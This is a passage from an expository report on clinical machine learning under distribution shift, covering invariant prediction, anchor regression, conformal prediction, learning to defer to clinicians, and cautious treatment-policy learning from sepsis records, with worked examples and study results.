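A developer who can't draw a causal diagram can look for stable relationships in data from several hospitals. Jonas Peters, Peter Bühlmann and Nicolai Meinshausen introduced this approach, called invariant causal prediction, in 2016. For each set of candidate predictors, the developer fits a model of the outcome, tests whether the same relationship holds at every hospital, and rejects the set if it doesn't. The original method keeps only the predictors that appear in every set that passes, while some later versions keep whichever passing set predicts best. With 20 candidate predictors there are over a million sets, so large problems need shortcuts.

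The method needs at least two sites, but how they differ matters more than how many there are. With data from hospitals A and B, it would reject the lactate order, because the order's link with death differs between them. With data from ten hospitals that all order lactate tests the way A does, it would accept the order. Subbaswamy and Saria describe the same danger for X-rays. If the training hospitals have different machines but the same imaging protocol, the developers won't know that the model depends on the protocol. The test may also miss a real difference when sites are small.

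Invariant prediction also assumes that the outcome depends on its causes in the same way everywhere. This assumption would fail at a hospital whose better treatment saves more patients than other hospitals save among similar patients. Graph surgery can sometimes handle this by using only the outcome's effects as predictors.

But effects are a problem for invariant prediction, because their link to the outcome depends on how common the outcome is. An invariance test would reject the sepsis alert from the earlier example, because a smaller share of its alerts were correct where sepsis was rarer. The alert is still useful, though, because a hospital could adjust for its own sepsis rate.

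### Anchor regression

Anchor regression does not accept or reject predictors outright. It penalises a model whose predictions are too high on average at some hospitals and too low at others. The variable that marks the differences, usually the hospital, is called the anchor. The developer minimises the total, over all hospitals, of

sum of squared errors + (γ − 1) × number of patients × (average error)².

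If γ is 1, the penalty disappears and training minimizes the average loss. Suppose one model has a mean squared error of 0.90 across two equally large hospitals, but its predictions average 0.3 too high at one and 0.3 too low at the other. A second model has a mean squared error of 0.95, but its predictions average only 0.1 too high at one hospital and 0.1 too low at the other. The first model is better if γ is 1, but if γ is 2, their scores are 0.99 and 0.96, so the second is better.

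The method's theory allows for hidden causes, but it assumes linear relationships and an anchor that no other variable in the model affects. It also assumes that a new hospital differs from the training hospitals in the same directions as they differ from one another. The ambiguity set is therefore based on observed differences between hospitals rather than an abstract distance. Setting γ to 4 covers shifts about twice as large as those in the training data. The method can run with two sites, but they differ in only one direction, and six sites differ in at most five.

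Londschien, Burger and colleagues (2025), in *Domain Generalization and Adaptation in Intensive Care with Anchor Regression*, tested the method on nine intensive-care databases with 400,000 patients in the United States, Europe and China. They trained on five or six databases and tested on one they had left out. One task was to predict creatinine, a marker of kidney function, 24 hours ahead. In a version of the method built from decision trees, the penalty lowered the mean squared error by about 1% in four databases and about 3% in another, from a Chinese children's hospital.

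Those gains look small, so the researchers also calculated how many local patients a hospital would need to train a model from scratch that performed as well as the outside one. The penalty roughly doubled that number in the databases that benefited most on this measure. The children's hospital still needed fewer than 100 of its own patients to match the outside model, so collecting local data there would be far more useful than improving the penalty.

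The gains also come from whichever value of γ worked best on the new database, but a hospital would have to choose γ in advance. When Londschien and colleagues chose γ by leaving out one training database at a time, they usually got a value between 1 and 4, which was too small for the most unusual databases.

It is also unclear how much of the benefit is causal. The penalty still helped when the researchers used diagnosis codes as anchors, which breaks the theory's assumptions because staff assign the codes at the end of a stay. Londschien and colleagues take this as a sign that the method is robust to such violations, but it could also mean that the penalty works partly by restraining the model in general. In the linear models, making the ordinary penalty on coefficients ten times stronger made the best γ about ten times smaller, as if the two penalties were partly interchangeable.

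### Changes in what staff record

Some developers leave out information about when staff order tests, hoping that their model will transfer better. *Prediction of Survival Outcomes under Clinical Presence Shift* (Jeanselme, Martin and colleagues, 2025) examines whether this works. Its neural network, DeepJoint, predicts survival, when the next tests will happen, and which ones staff will order.

Researchers tested DeepJoint on records of 31,692 intensive-care patients at one Boston hospital, where weekend patients who later did well had fewer tests than similar weekday patients. They trained one version of each model on weekday patients and another on weekend patients, then tested both on weekend patients. The C-index of the two versions differed by 0.011 for DeepJoint, 0.016 for a network that ignored recording patterns, and 0.011 for a simpler network that received the timing and missing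 tests as ordinary inputs.

The standard deviations were about 0.01, so this is weak evidence that DeepJoint transfers better than the others. It does count against the idea that ignoring recording patterns makes a model safer. The lactate example suggests why, since the test results themselves depend on whom doctors chose to test. A new hospital could differ from the original one much more than weekends differ from weekdays.

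### Hidden disease states and single datasets

Two methods from October 2026 are meant to relax the usual requirements. *DISCERN* (Zhu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) addresses models that combine several kinds of data when the true disease state is hidden. Suppose a study enrols older people with Alzheimer's disease and younger healthy people. Brain scans and memory scores both change with age, so they can agree with each other while mostly reflecting the person's age.

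DISCERN sorts patients into hidden disease states and compares each state across at least three groups with different enrolment. It then estimates which part of the evidence varies with enrolment and subtracts it. The theory assumes bell-shaped data within each state and the same measurement methods everywhere. In simulations that reversed the link between background and disease, the method raised the AUROC for the hidden state from 0.043 to 0.883 in one setting and from 0.265 to 0.825 in another.

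However, the researchers had given the model the simulator's own underlying variables. When it had to learn them from the raw data, its AUROCs were 0.118 and 0.306, both worse than guessing. A hospital has only raw data, so the simulations support the theory much more than they support using the method in a clinic.

*Causal Robustness from Synthetic Environments* (Yang, Scheidegger and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that needs only one dataset. It assumes that the outcome equals a function of its causes plus random noise whose size doesn't depend on that function's value. A model that matches this function should then make errors of the same average size for patients with low and high predictions. The method creates artificial sites by selecting patients whose predictions fall below various cut-offs, and penalises the model if its average squared error differs between these sites. A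 wrong model can also have the same error at every site, so the proof that the method finds the true causes requires a further condition.

The assumption about noise rules out many clinical outcomes. For a yes-or-no outcome such as death, even a perfect model has larger squared errors at a risk of 50% than at 10%. The method is better suited to continuous outcomes such as creatinine. Yang and colleagues tested it on simulations and on cells with altered genes, but not on patients. When they combined it with a method that uses several real sites, it had the lowest worst-case error in most settings.

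### Does average-loss training do just as well?

Training a model to minimize its average loss often works as well as using methods designed for new sites. A 2021 benchmark by Ishaan Gulrajani and David Lopez-Paz found this on standard image datasets when the average-loss training was carefully tuned. Jeanselme and colleagues cite medical studies in which the specialized methods also failed to do better, including one across American intensive-care units and another across years at a single hospital. Zhu and colleagues found a similar result when they trained models on one American intensive-care database to predict death and tested them on another.

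| AUROC in the other database | eICU to MIMIC-IV | MIMIC-IV to eICU |
|---|---|---|
| Average loss, data types combined early | 0.808 | 0.783 |
| Average loss, data types combined late | 0.793 | 0.792 |
| Worst-group training | 0.810 | 0.778 |
| Equalising the loss across groups | 0.804 | 0.778 |
| Matching feature statistics across groups | 0.805 | 0.774 |
| Averaging the model's weights during training | 0.820 | 0.790 |
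| DISCERN's network, average loss | 0.782 | 0.777 |
| DISCERN | 0.818 | 0.812 |

Of the three methods designed for differences between groups, only worst-group training beat the best average-loss model, by 0.002 in one direction. DISCERN beat the same network trained on average loss by about 0.035 in both directions, but that network was a weak baseline. Averaging a model's weights over many training steps did as well as DISCERN in one direction. Zhu and colleagues call these clinical results exploratory. An earlier version of DISCERN did worse than average-loss training at diagnosing Alzheimer's disease in older patients (0.711 against 0.738).

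Training a model to minimize average loss may work well because a large, varied dataset already makes the model less likely to rely on one hospital's practices. An unstable predictor can also remain useful if its relationship to the outcome changes only a little between hospitals. In Subbaswamy and colleagues' simulations, ordinary regression beat the stable methods when the new site resembled the training sites, but its error grew quickly as the new site differed more from them.

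Defenders of causal methods can reply that benchmarks with mild shifts are the wrong test. Londschien and colleagues found the largest gains in the databases least like the training data, and an average over all sites would hide those gains. Subbaswamy and Saria add that developers can use a causal diagram to learn in advance which changes a model can withstand, which they can't learn from a good benchmark score.

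This is a good argument for using causal knowledge when someone can name a specific relationship that is likely to change, such as one involving marks on skin photographs or the timing of blood tests. It is a much weaker argument for applying an invariance penalty to every model. The large reversals that favour causal methods in these studies were all simulated, and a developer who can't say what will change can't tell which predictors to protect against or how large to make γ.

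## When should a model abstain or hand the case to a clinician?

Clinical software usually gives an answer for every patient, including patients unlike any in its training data. A radiologist interviewed for *Patients’ and Physicians’ Perceptions of AI Integration in Prostate Cancer Diagnosis* complained that the software "will never say that it doesn’t know". Developers can change this by adding a third action to "treat" and "don't treat", called deferral, which passes the case to a clinician. But deferral takes the clinician's time, and the clinician may also be wrong.

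### When deferral is worth its cost

If the software acts on the model's prediction, the expected loss is the probability of a mistake multiplied by its harm. If it defers, the expected loss is the clinician's own expected loss on that patient, plus the cost of the clinician's time and any delay. The total loss is lowest if the software picks the smaller of the two for each patient. It should therefore defer when

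model's expected loss > clinician's expected loss + cost of deferral.

C. K. Chow published a simpler version in 1970 that treats the whole right-hand side as a constant. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) gives an example with a loss of 1 for a mistake and 0.2 for abstaining. The model should then answer "yes" if the probability of disease is above 80%, "no" if it is below 20%, and abstain in between. *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert* (Mozannar and Sontag, 2020) derives the version that includes the clinician's errors.

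Different mistakes usually do different amounts of harm. Suppose that failing to treat a sick patient costs 4 points and treating a healthy one costs 1, as in the two-state version of the choice between surveillance and treatment. If the probability of disease is *p*, the model's expected loss is 4*p* if it advises against treatment and 1 − *p* if it advises treatment. A clinician who is wrong about 10% of patients, whether sick or healthy, has an expected loss of 0.1 × (4*p* + 1 − *p*). With a deferral cost of 0.2 points, the rule gives these ranges:

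| Clinician's error rate | Don't treat | Defer | Treat |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | Below 8% | 8% to 54% | Above 54% |
| 20% | Below 12% | 12% to 38% | Above 38% |
| 40% | Below 20% | Never | Above 20% |

The range of predicted disease probabilities in which a model should defer is not centred on 50%, because missing a disease is worse than treating a healthy patient. If the clinician is wrong 40% of the time, the model should never defer, even at a probability of 20%, where the prediction gives no reason to prefer treating or not treating. A model's uncertainty therefore justifies deferral only if the clinician is likely to do better.

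### Uncertain outcomes and unfamiliar patients

Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues (2021), in *Machine Learning with a Reject Option*, distinguish two main reasons for a model to abstain. One is ambiguity. If half of the patients with certain features die, the right prediction for such a patient is a 50% risk of death, and more records with the same features would not move it closer to 0% or 100%. The other is novelty, when a patient is very different from everyone in the training data.

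A model's score can show that a case is ambiguous, but it may not show that the case is unlike the training data. Suppose a model was trained on patients with lactate levels between 1 and 5 mmol/L and learned that each extra unit doubles the odds of death. It predicts a 2% risk of death for a patient with a level of 1. Another hospital reports lactate in mg/dL, so the same patient's reading there is 9. The model treats this as 9 mmol/L, doubles the odds eight times and predicts a risk of 84%. That would pass the 80% cut-off in the example of Chow's rule, even though no patient in the training data had a reading near 9.

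A separate filter could catch this patient by comparing the reading with the training records before the model runs. Another approach is to train several models that fit the old records about equally well. They tend to agree about familiar patients but can disagree about unfamiliar ones, because no training data constrain their predictions for those patients. Monte Carlo dropout is a version of this approach that needs less computation. It runs one neural network many times with random parts switched off and measures how much the predictions vary.

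*Quantifying Epistemic Uncertainty in Predictions for Safer Health AI Performance* (2025) tested Monte Carlo dropout on quarterly batches of Mexican COVID-19 records. The researchers flagged patients whose predictions were more uncertain than those for 95% of the training patients. Performance on the other patients barely changed over time, and the flagged patients accounted for most of the errors. These results are encouraging, but the researchers did not test whether clinicians would have judged the flagged cases better.

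These filters can also flag patients who are unusual in harmless ways, and they can miss concept shift, because a new treatment may change patients' outcomes without making their features look unfamiliar. Hospitals need to monitor whole populations over time to find such changes.

### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction turns a model's scores into a list of possible diagnoses, with a guarantee about how often the list contains the right one. Angelopoulos and Bates (2021), in *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification*, describe the most common version:

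1. Hold out some patients with known diagnoses, say 500, from the training data.
2. Give each of them a score of 1 minus the probability that the model assigned to the correct diagnosis. A high score means the model was badly wrong.
3. Sort the scores from lowest to highest. For a 90% guarantee, take the score at position 0.9 × (500 + 1), rounded up, which is the 451st. This is the cut-off.
4. For a new patient, list every diagnosis whose score is no higher than the cut-off.

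If the cut-off is 0.85, the list includes every diagnosis with a probability of at least 15%. For a breathless patient with probabilities of 60% for pneumonia, 25% for heart failure, 10% for a blood clot and 5% for asthma, the list would include pneumonia and heart failure.

The list is guaranteed to contain the correct diagnosis at least 90% of the time, on average. This share is called the coverage. The proof assumes that the new patient and the 500 held-out ones all come from the same population. The new patient's score is then equally likely to have any rank among the 501, so the chance that it is among the lowest 451 is 451/501, or just over 90%. The guarantee holds even for a poor model, but the lists will then be long.

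If a hospital lets the software act when the list has one diagnosis and defer otherwise, the software can be wrong more often than the guaranteed error rate when it acts, because the guarantee covers all patients together. Suppose the list includes the right diagnosis for 90% of 1,000 patients. If 600 get one diagnosis and the other 400 get a longer list that always includes the right one, all 100 errors are among the 600, and the software is right for only about 83% of the patients it handles alone.

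*Validation of conformal prediction in cervical atypia classification* compared the method's lists of possible diagnoses with the labels that several experts had given each image of cervical cells. The lists reliably included the true class but often added unlikely ones, which could lead a clinician to order unnecessary tests.

### When the new patients are different

Suppose coverage is 94% in younger patients, who make up nine-tenths of the held-out group, and 54% in older patients, who make up the rest. Average coverage is 0.9 × 94% + 0.1 × 54% = 90%. If half the patients at a new hospital are older, coverage there is only 74%, even though the lists are as accurate as before within each age group.

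*Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift* (Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues, 2019) corrects for this by weighting the held-out scores. Each patient's weight is the frequency of such patients in the new population divided by their frequency in the old one. If older patients go from 10% to 50% of the population, each one counts 5 times (50%/10%) and each younger patient counts 0.56 times (50%/90%). The cut-off then rises until the lists include the correct diagnosis for 90% of patients in the new mix. With many features, software has to estimate the weights, but it can do so before the new patients' diagnoses are known.

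Tibshirani and colleagues tested this on data about noise from aircraft wings. When they changed the mix of cases, coverage fell to 82.2%, below the 90% target. Weighting raised it to 90.8%, but they used the true weights, which a hospital would not have. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) applies the same idea to prevalence shift, with weights based on how common each disease is in the old and new populations.

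Weighting makes the held-out data less informative because a few patients count for so much. A common rule of thumb estimates the effective number of patients by squaring the sum of the weights and dividing by the sum of the squared weights, which gives about 180 for the 500 patients in our example. The 90% is also an average over all the held-out samples a hospital might have drawn, so the rate may be lower for the one sample it has. Some stricter guarantees for a single sample depend on the largest weight. *Sharp training-conditional coverage for conformal prediction under covariate shift* (2026) gives an example where one small group has a weight of 21 and everyone else has a weight of about 1, which makes such a guarantee as weak as if there were 21 times fewer patients.

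The method also requires every kind of new patient to appear in the old population, an assumption that *KMM-CP* (2026) states formally. Reweighting adult patients cannot show how the model will perform on children. Even with the right weights, coverage could be 98% in younger patients and 82% in older ones. If the hospital knows which groups matter, it can calculate a separate cut-off for each, which gives 90% coverage in both age groups whatever the mix, but each group then needs enough held-out patients.

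Weighting for covariate shift does not help if the link between features and diagnosis has changed. *A Generalizable and Interpretable Framework for Molecular Subtype Classification* tested conformal prediction on subtypes of pancreatic cancer in a new group of patients. Coverage was 84.7% both with and without weighting, below the 95% target.

A hospital can instead collect its own held-out patients, as researchers did for retinal scans in *Noise-aware dynamic convolution for improved generalizability of retinal disease diagnosis*. They recalculated the cut-offs using 10% of the new site's labelled scans. These are the results for two of the models at the most difficult site reported here:

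| | Coverage, old cut-offs | Coverage, local cut-offs | Lists with one diagnosis, old | Lists with one diagnosis, local |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic network | 85% | 96% | 70% | 26% |
| Dynamic network | 75% | 95% | 95% | 21% |

With the old cut-offs, the dynamic network gave a single diagnosis for nearly every scan and was often wrong. Local cut-offs corrected the coverage, but clinicians would have to resolve more than three-quarters of the scans. At another site, where the models transferred better, local cut-offs raised coverage from 92% to 95%, and about nine in ten lists still contained a single diagnosis.

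### Training the model and the deferral rule together

Developers often train a model first and decide later when it should defer. This can waste the model's capacity on patients whom clinicians already diagnose well. Suppose 70% of patients have disease type A and 30% have type B, and a clinician is right about 95% of type A and 70% of type B. The developers can choose between two models, and deferral is free:

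| | Right about type A | Right about type B | Accuracy alone | Accuracy with the clinician |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 90% | 60% | 81% | 87.5% |
| Model 2 | 70% | 90% | 76% | 93.5% |

Model 2 is much more useful alongside a clinician, although average-loss training would favour Model 1. The clinician is better than Model 1 at both types of case, so Model 1 adds nothing. Model 2 is worse on its own, but it can handle type B cases and defer type A cases to the clinician.

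*Learning to defer* means training the model and the deferral rule with the clinician's strengths in mind, as *Predict Responsibly* (2017) proposed. Mozannar and Sontag add "defer" to the list of possible diagnoses. Their training loss penalises a low score for the correct diagnosis and, if the clinician was right about that patient, a low score for "defer" as well. In use, the software takes the option with the highest score. They prove that, with enough data and a flexible enough model, this leads to the deferral rule above when the cost of the clinician's time is zero. The method needs records of clinicians' decisions, but Mozannar and Sontag's chest X-ray tests used simulated experts.

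A deferral rule learned from past patients can fail on new ones. *Is Uncertainty Quantification a Viable Alternative to Learned Deferral?* (Wundram and Baumgartner, 2025) compared two learned rules with five measures of uncertainty on 101,442 retinal photographs, about 3% of which showed glaucoma. If a rule defers the right images, accuracy on the rest should rise as it defers more. With one learned rule, accuracy started to fall once about 15% of images were deferred, and with the other, once about 40% were. One of these rules had learned to defer mostly images with glaucoma, whether or not the model was likely to get them wrong.

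On images with added noise, that rule mainly deferred ones the model would have classified correctly. Several of the uncertainty measures did better, but Monte Carlo dropout, which had worked on the Mexican records, did badly even on ordinary images. When Wundram and Baumgartner tried photographs from a new camera, every model classified them so poorly that testing deferral was pointless. A hospital with this problem should stop using the model on images from that camera rather than try to pick out the difficult patients.

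### What clinicians do with deferred cases

Most studies of deferral assume that clinicians would decide the same way after a model defers as they did in the past. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2025) tested this assumption with 259 clinicians from nine American states. Each read nine written cases of acute respiratory failure, which can be due to pneumonia, heart failure, chronic obstructive pulmonary disease or a combination of these. The clinicians handled the first three cases without AI. For the other six, the researchers randomly assigned them to see either all of the AI's predictions or only the correct ones, with "the model defers to you" in place of the rest.

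The results below are for the diagnoses where the researchers' system identified the AI's prediction as potentially harmful:

| | Correct treatment decisions | Unnecessary treatment | Missed treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 62% | 40% | 31% |
| AI prediction shown | 50% | 55% | 41% |
| AI deferred | 55% | 41% | 42% |

The second column is the share of patients without a condition who were treated for it, and the third is the share with a condition who were not. Deferral prevented the extra unnecessary treatment but not the extra missed treatment. Compared with no AI, deferral led to a statistically significant increase in missed treatment but no statistically significant difference in overall accuracy. Jabbour and colleagues suggest that clinicians may have read a deferral as a sign that the condition was absent, even though they had confirmed that it did not mean this. Missed treatment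 rose by 13 percentage points among clinicians who had never used such tools and by 2 points among those who had, but the study was too small for a firm comparison.

The deferral system was also unrealistically good. It used the known diagnoses to withhold every wrong prediction, and only about 11% of the predictions it withheld were correct. A real system would show clinicians some wrong predictions. The study used written cases, so clinicians might be more careful with real patients. Still, a hospital applying the deferral rule should use the clinicians' error rate after a deferral, which was 42% for missed treatment in this study, instead of their 31% rate without AI.

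In a larger Dutch study of breast screening from 2025, researchers applied a deferral rule to past mammograms. RSNA, the Radiological Society of North America, reports that the AI was certain enough to decide 38% of the exams alone, while two radiologists read each of the others. According to AuntMinnie's *Hybrid AI reading shows success in breast cancer screening*, the strategy found as many cancers as having two radiologists read everything (6.6 per 1,000 women) and recalled about as many women for more tests (roughly 24 per 1,000). The AI's AUROC was 0.96 on exams it was certain about and 0.87 on the others, so its uncertainty did identify the exams it read less accurately. However, the researchers reused decisions that radiologists had already made, which assumes that radiologists would decide the same way under the deferral rule. That assumption failed in the respiratory study.

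The Swedish MASAI trial tested a milder form of deferral, in which a radiologist still read every exam. ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* reports that the trial randomly assigned more than 100,000 women to ordinary screening by two radiologists or to screening with AI, which sent low-risk exams to one radiologist and high-risk exams to two. In interim results for 80,033 women, summarised in *The Future of Breast Cancer Organized Screening Program Through Artificial Intelligence*, screening with AI found 6.1 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.1 for ordinary screening, and reduced radiologists' reading by 44.3%. The false-positive rate was 1.5% in both groups.

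This trial is much stronger evidence than a simulation, because radiologists knew about the AI and patients received the resulting care. But the AI also helped radiologists detect cancers, so the trial can't show how much of the benefit came from the way the AI distributed the exams. The trial also didn't test what happens when software makes some decisions alone.

### Hard cases, limited time and unequal deferral

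Deferring cases that are hard for a model may not help, because they may be hard for clinicians too. If a scan is too blurred to show whether a patient has cancer, a radiologist looking at the same scan may do no better. *OmniMed-Jev* (2026) cites research in which escalating medical questions according to the model's confidence did not improve cost-efficiency. Deferral is most useful when the clinician has information that the model lacks, for example from examining the patient.

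Sometimes the best action is to get more information before anyone decides. *Decide, Ask, or Defer* (2026) treats asking a question as a separate option for medical language models, alongside answering and deferring. It also cites a test in which such models often answered even when they had an explicit option to abstain. Handing cases to clinicians can't protect patients if the model rarely abstains, however good the clinicians are.

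Clinicians' limited time is another problem, especially after a distribution shift. *Uncertainty-Aware Prediction Across Endoscopic Domains* tested a model on digestive tract images with a different resolution from its training images. The model had to defer 75% of the cases to raise its accuracy from 68% overall to 85% on the cases it kept, and it still missed 39% of the abnormal cases among those. A clinic using it to save time would have to review most images and could not safely ignore the rest.

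If a clinic can't review every deferred case, it should prioritize the cases where a clinician would help most. Suppose the model is 50% likely to be right about one patient and the clinician 55%, while for another patient the figures are 70% and 95%. The model is less certain about the first patient, but deferral helps the second five times as much if a mistake would be equally harmful for either patient. *Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints* (2024) extends the approach to several experts who can each take a limited number of cases.

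A model can also defer more often for some groups of patients than for others. *Hybrid AI-Radiologist Mammography Strategy Cuts Workload by 38% Without Sacrificing Accuracy*, in Applied Radiology, reports that younger women with denser breasts in the Dutch study were more likely to need a human reading. That may benefit them if radiologists read their scans better than the AI does, but it could harm them if it means a longer wait. Too little deferral can also harm a group if the model is confidently wrong about its members.

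Equal deferral rates across patient groups may not be fairer. In the coverage example, raising coverage in older patients from 54% to 90% requires longer lists of diagnoses, so a hospital that defers every case with more than one listed diagnosis would probably send more older patients to clinicians. Keeping their deferral rate equal to younger patients' could leave more of them with a single, wrong diagnosis. Hospitals should therefore compare waiting times and final errors between groups, as well as deferral rates.

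## How can treatment policies be learned cautiously from past records?

Some clinical AI systems recommend treatments rather than only predicting risk. They learn from records of what doctors did and how their patients fared. This is harder than prediction because each record shows the result of the treatment the patient received, but not what would have happened with a different one.

Doctors also tend to give stronger treatment to sicker patients. Suppose a drug lowers the death rate from 50% to 40% in severe shock and from 10% to 8% in mild shock, and doctors give it to 80 of 100 severe patients and 10 of 100 mild ones. About 36% of the treated patients die, compared with 17% of the untreated, even though the drug cuts the death rate by a fifth in both severe and mild shock. The drug therefore appears to increase deaths unless the analyst knows how ill each patient was and compares patients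 with similar severity.

### Risk models and treatment choice

Van Geloven, Keogh and colleagues (2025) warn in *The Risks of Risk Assessment* (Annals of Internal Medicine) that the same problem affects ordinary risk models when doctors use them to choose treatments. They entered a 75-year-old smoker on blood-pressure medication into a New Zealand heart calculator, which gave her a five-year risk of 15%. When they changed the medication entry to "no", the risk fell to 11%. Stopping her tablets would not produce that drop. The estimate fell because people on the medication are more likely to have a history of high blood pressure, which the calculator leaves out.

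Developers sometimes try to avoid this by training only on patients who received the same treatment. But a model trained on people without blood-pressure medication would still give this woman a risk of about 11%, because those people were healthier to begin with. Van Geloven and colleagues cite a review of 58 studies of models for patients on ECMO, a machine that takes over the work of the heart and lungs. All 58 included only patients who had been put on the machine, yet 11 were explicitly meant to help doctors decide whom to put on it.

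Ignoring treatment altogether can be worse. A model meant to identify pneumonia patients who could safely stay at home predicted a low risk of death for those with asthma. These patients had probably done well because hospitals treated them intensively, so sending them home would have removed the reason for their low risk. QRISK3, a version of the British heart calculator, has a milder form of the problem. Some people in its training data started statins during follow-up, so a low score doesn't prove that someone would be safe without statins.

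Van Geloven and colleagues want developers to estimate a patient's risk separately under each treatment option. This requires either data on why doctors chose each treatment or a randomised trial, though trials are often too small or selective for individual predictions. This advice matters less for a sepsis alert that only sends a nurse to the bedside than for a score that decides who gets a drug.

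### Policies and their value

Septic shock is a severe form of sepsis with dangerously low blood pressure. Doctors usually start treatment with norepinephrine, a vasopressor (a drug that raises blood pressure by tightening the blood vessels), and may add a second vasopressor, vasopressin. They can reconsider the treatment every hour, and each choice affects the patient's condition an hour later.

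A policy is a rule that assigns a treatment to every patient state, meaning the patient's measurements and current drugs at one moment. Its value is the average total reward if doctors treated everyone by that rule. If the reward is 1 for survival and 0 for death, the value is the survival rate. Reinforcement learning methods search for the policy with the highest value. They can learn a game by trial and error, but in intensive care they usually have to learn from records alone.

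Analysts can estimate a new policy's value from past records by importance sampling, which reweights the patients who happened to get the treatments the policy recommends. If the policy would start vasopressin in a certain patient state, and doctors did so for a quarter of such patients, each treated patient counts four times. Over a series of decisions the weights multiply, and few patients got the recommended treatment at every step. If doctors and the policy have a 90% chance of agreeing each hour, only 8% of patients match for a whole day, and about three in a million match for five days.

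A new policy also creates patient states that doctors have rarely seen. If it starts vasopressin early, many patients with mild shock will be on both drugs. The records may contain only a few such patients, and those few were probably unusual in some way. So the policy can cause a distribution shift even in the hospital that supplied the data.

### The AI Clinician

Matthieu Komorowski and colleagues published the best-known early system, the AI Clinician, in 2018. It sorted patients with sepsis into 750 states and, every four hours, recommended one of 25 combinations of fluid and vasopressor doses. The researchers trained it on about 17,000 intensive-care admissions in Boston and tested it on about 79,000 at other American hospitals. On average it recommended less fluid and more vasopressor than doctors had given, and patients whose doses were closest to its recommendations had the lowest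 death rates.

Critics pointed out that this pattern doesn't prove the recommendations help. Patients with a straightforward illness could be more likely to get the recommended doses and more likely to survive. Omer Gottesman and colleagues warned in 2019 that records may omit the reasons for treatment, and that few patients' treatment matches a new policy over many decisions. Russell Jeter and colleagues examined the system's advice for individual patients and questioned whether it had learned the best treatment. Komorowski's team had already excluded treatments that doctors rarely gave in a particular patient state. That prevents some recommendations based on very little data, but it doesn't help if sicker patients got different doses for reasons missing from the records.

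### Planning for the worst transitions

The usual planning equation works backwards from the end of treatment. It sets the value V of a patient state *s* to

V(s) = max over treatments a of [ r(s, a) + γ × average V of the next state ],

where r is the immediate reward and γ is a number, at most 1, that makes later rewards count for less. The average depends on the transition probabilities, which are the chances of moving from this state to each possible next one. Analysts estimate them from the records.

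Garud Iyengar, and separately Arnab Nilim and Laurent El Ghaoui, published a robust version in 2005. It replaces the single estimate with an ambiguity set U(s, a) of transition probabilities that could be true:

V(s) = max over a of [ r(s, a) + γ × min over P in U(s, a) of (average V of the next state under P) ].

Each treatment is therefore valued as if the patient's chances were the worst in the set, which applies Wald's maximin rule at every step. Suppose recovery is worth 1, continued shock 0.5 and death 0, with no immediate rewards and γ = 1. Doctors have often used the usual treatment, so its set allows for only up to 2% of patients dying instead of recovering. They have rarely used the new treatment, so its set allows for up to 10%.

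| | Recovers | Still in shock | Dies | Estimated value | Worst-case value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usual treatment | 40% | 50% | 10% | 0.65 | 0.63 |
| New treatment | 55% | 30% | 15% | 0.70 | 0.60 |

Robust planning picks the usual treatment where ordinary planning would pick the new one. To keep the calculation manageable, the standard robust method assumes the worst case separately for each patient state and treatment, so its caution builds up over time. If a patient's estimated chance of surviving each hour is 99% but the uncertainty set allows for 98%, the robust estimate of survival over 24 hours is 62% instead of 79%. That is too pessimistic if the hourly estimates are unlikely to all be wrong in the same direction.

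### Pessimism about rare treatments

Pessimistic learning is a simpler way to be cautious. It lowers each treatment's estimated value, often to the bottom of a confidence interval, and then picks the treatment with the highest reduced value. The reduction is larger for treatments with fewer relevant records.

Caution is needed because chance can make a rarely used treatment look better than it is. Suppose 20 rare treatments all have a true survival rate of 80%, and the records contain 37 patients for each. The highest survival rate observed among them will be about 91% on average. A program that relies on these estimates alone will pick that treatment for a benefit that doesn't exist. With thousands of combinations of patient states and doses, it will make this mistake constantly.

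But pessimism can also reject a treatment worth trying. Suppose the survival rate is between 78% and 82% for treatment A and between 70% and 95% for treatment B, which is rarely used. If the ranges reflect only random error, they correspond to roughly 1,600 patients on A and 37 on B.

| | Lowest survival | Highest survival | Maximum regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treatment A | 78% | 82% | 17 points (95 − 78) |
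| Treatment B | 70% | 95% | 12 points (82 − 70) |

Pessimism picks A because 78% is better than 70%. Minimax regret picks B because B can lose at most 12 points, while A can lose up to 17. Like maximin, pessimism ignores how good B might be.

Giving everyone A also stops the hospital from learning about B. The range for B stays at 25 points, and B remains rare because few past patients received it. Under Manski's formula for splitting patients, 59% would get B. After 1,000 patients assigned at random, B's range would shrink to about 6 points, and the hospital would probably know which treatment was better.

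Pessimism is the safer choice for software that acts on records without supervision, especially when doctors' usual treatment is already good, but it is a poor way to decide what to study. Chenjun Xiao and colleagues proved in 2021 that, for one-step decisions, pessimistic, neutral and optimistic rules all have about the same worst-case regret, so regret alone is no reason to prefer pessimism. I would use pessimism to decide what a program may recommend today, and regret to decide which treatments to compare in a trial.

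### Allowing for causes that nobody recorded

More records narrow a range of estimates only if the uncertainty comes from chance. They don't reduce the uncertainty from hidden confounding, where something missing from the records affects both the treatment and the outcome. For example, a doctor may withhold a drug because a patient looks grey and exhausted, but the database has no field for how the patient looks.

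Analysts can allow for hidden causes by assuming a limit on how strongly they could have affected treatment. Suppose doctors gave a drug to 500 of 1,000 patients who look identical in the records, and 400 of those 500 survived. If the other 500 were equally ill, the survival rate with everyone on the drug would be 80%.

If a hidden cause could have doubled or halved the odds of getting the drug, the 100 deaths among treated patients imply that between 50 and 200 untreated patients would also have died on it. With everyone treated, there would be 150 to 300 deaths in total, so the survival rate would be between 70% and 85%. If doctors had given the drug to only 200 of the 1,000 patients, with the same 80% survival among those treated, the range would widen to between 64% and 88%.

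In 2018, Nathan Kallus and Angela Zhou assumed a limit on how much unrecorded factors could affect the odds of treatment, then learned policies that minimise the largest regret possible within that limit, compared with current practice. If the limit is right, the new policy should do no worse than current practice, apart from random error. But the data can't confirm the limit. One rough check is to leave out a recorded factor, such as lactate, and measure how much it affects the odds of treatment, though an unrecorded factor could still have a stronger effect than any recorded one.

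### When to start vasopressin

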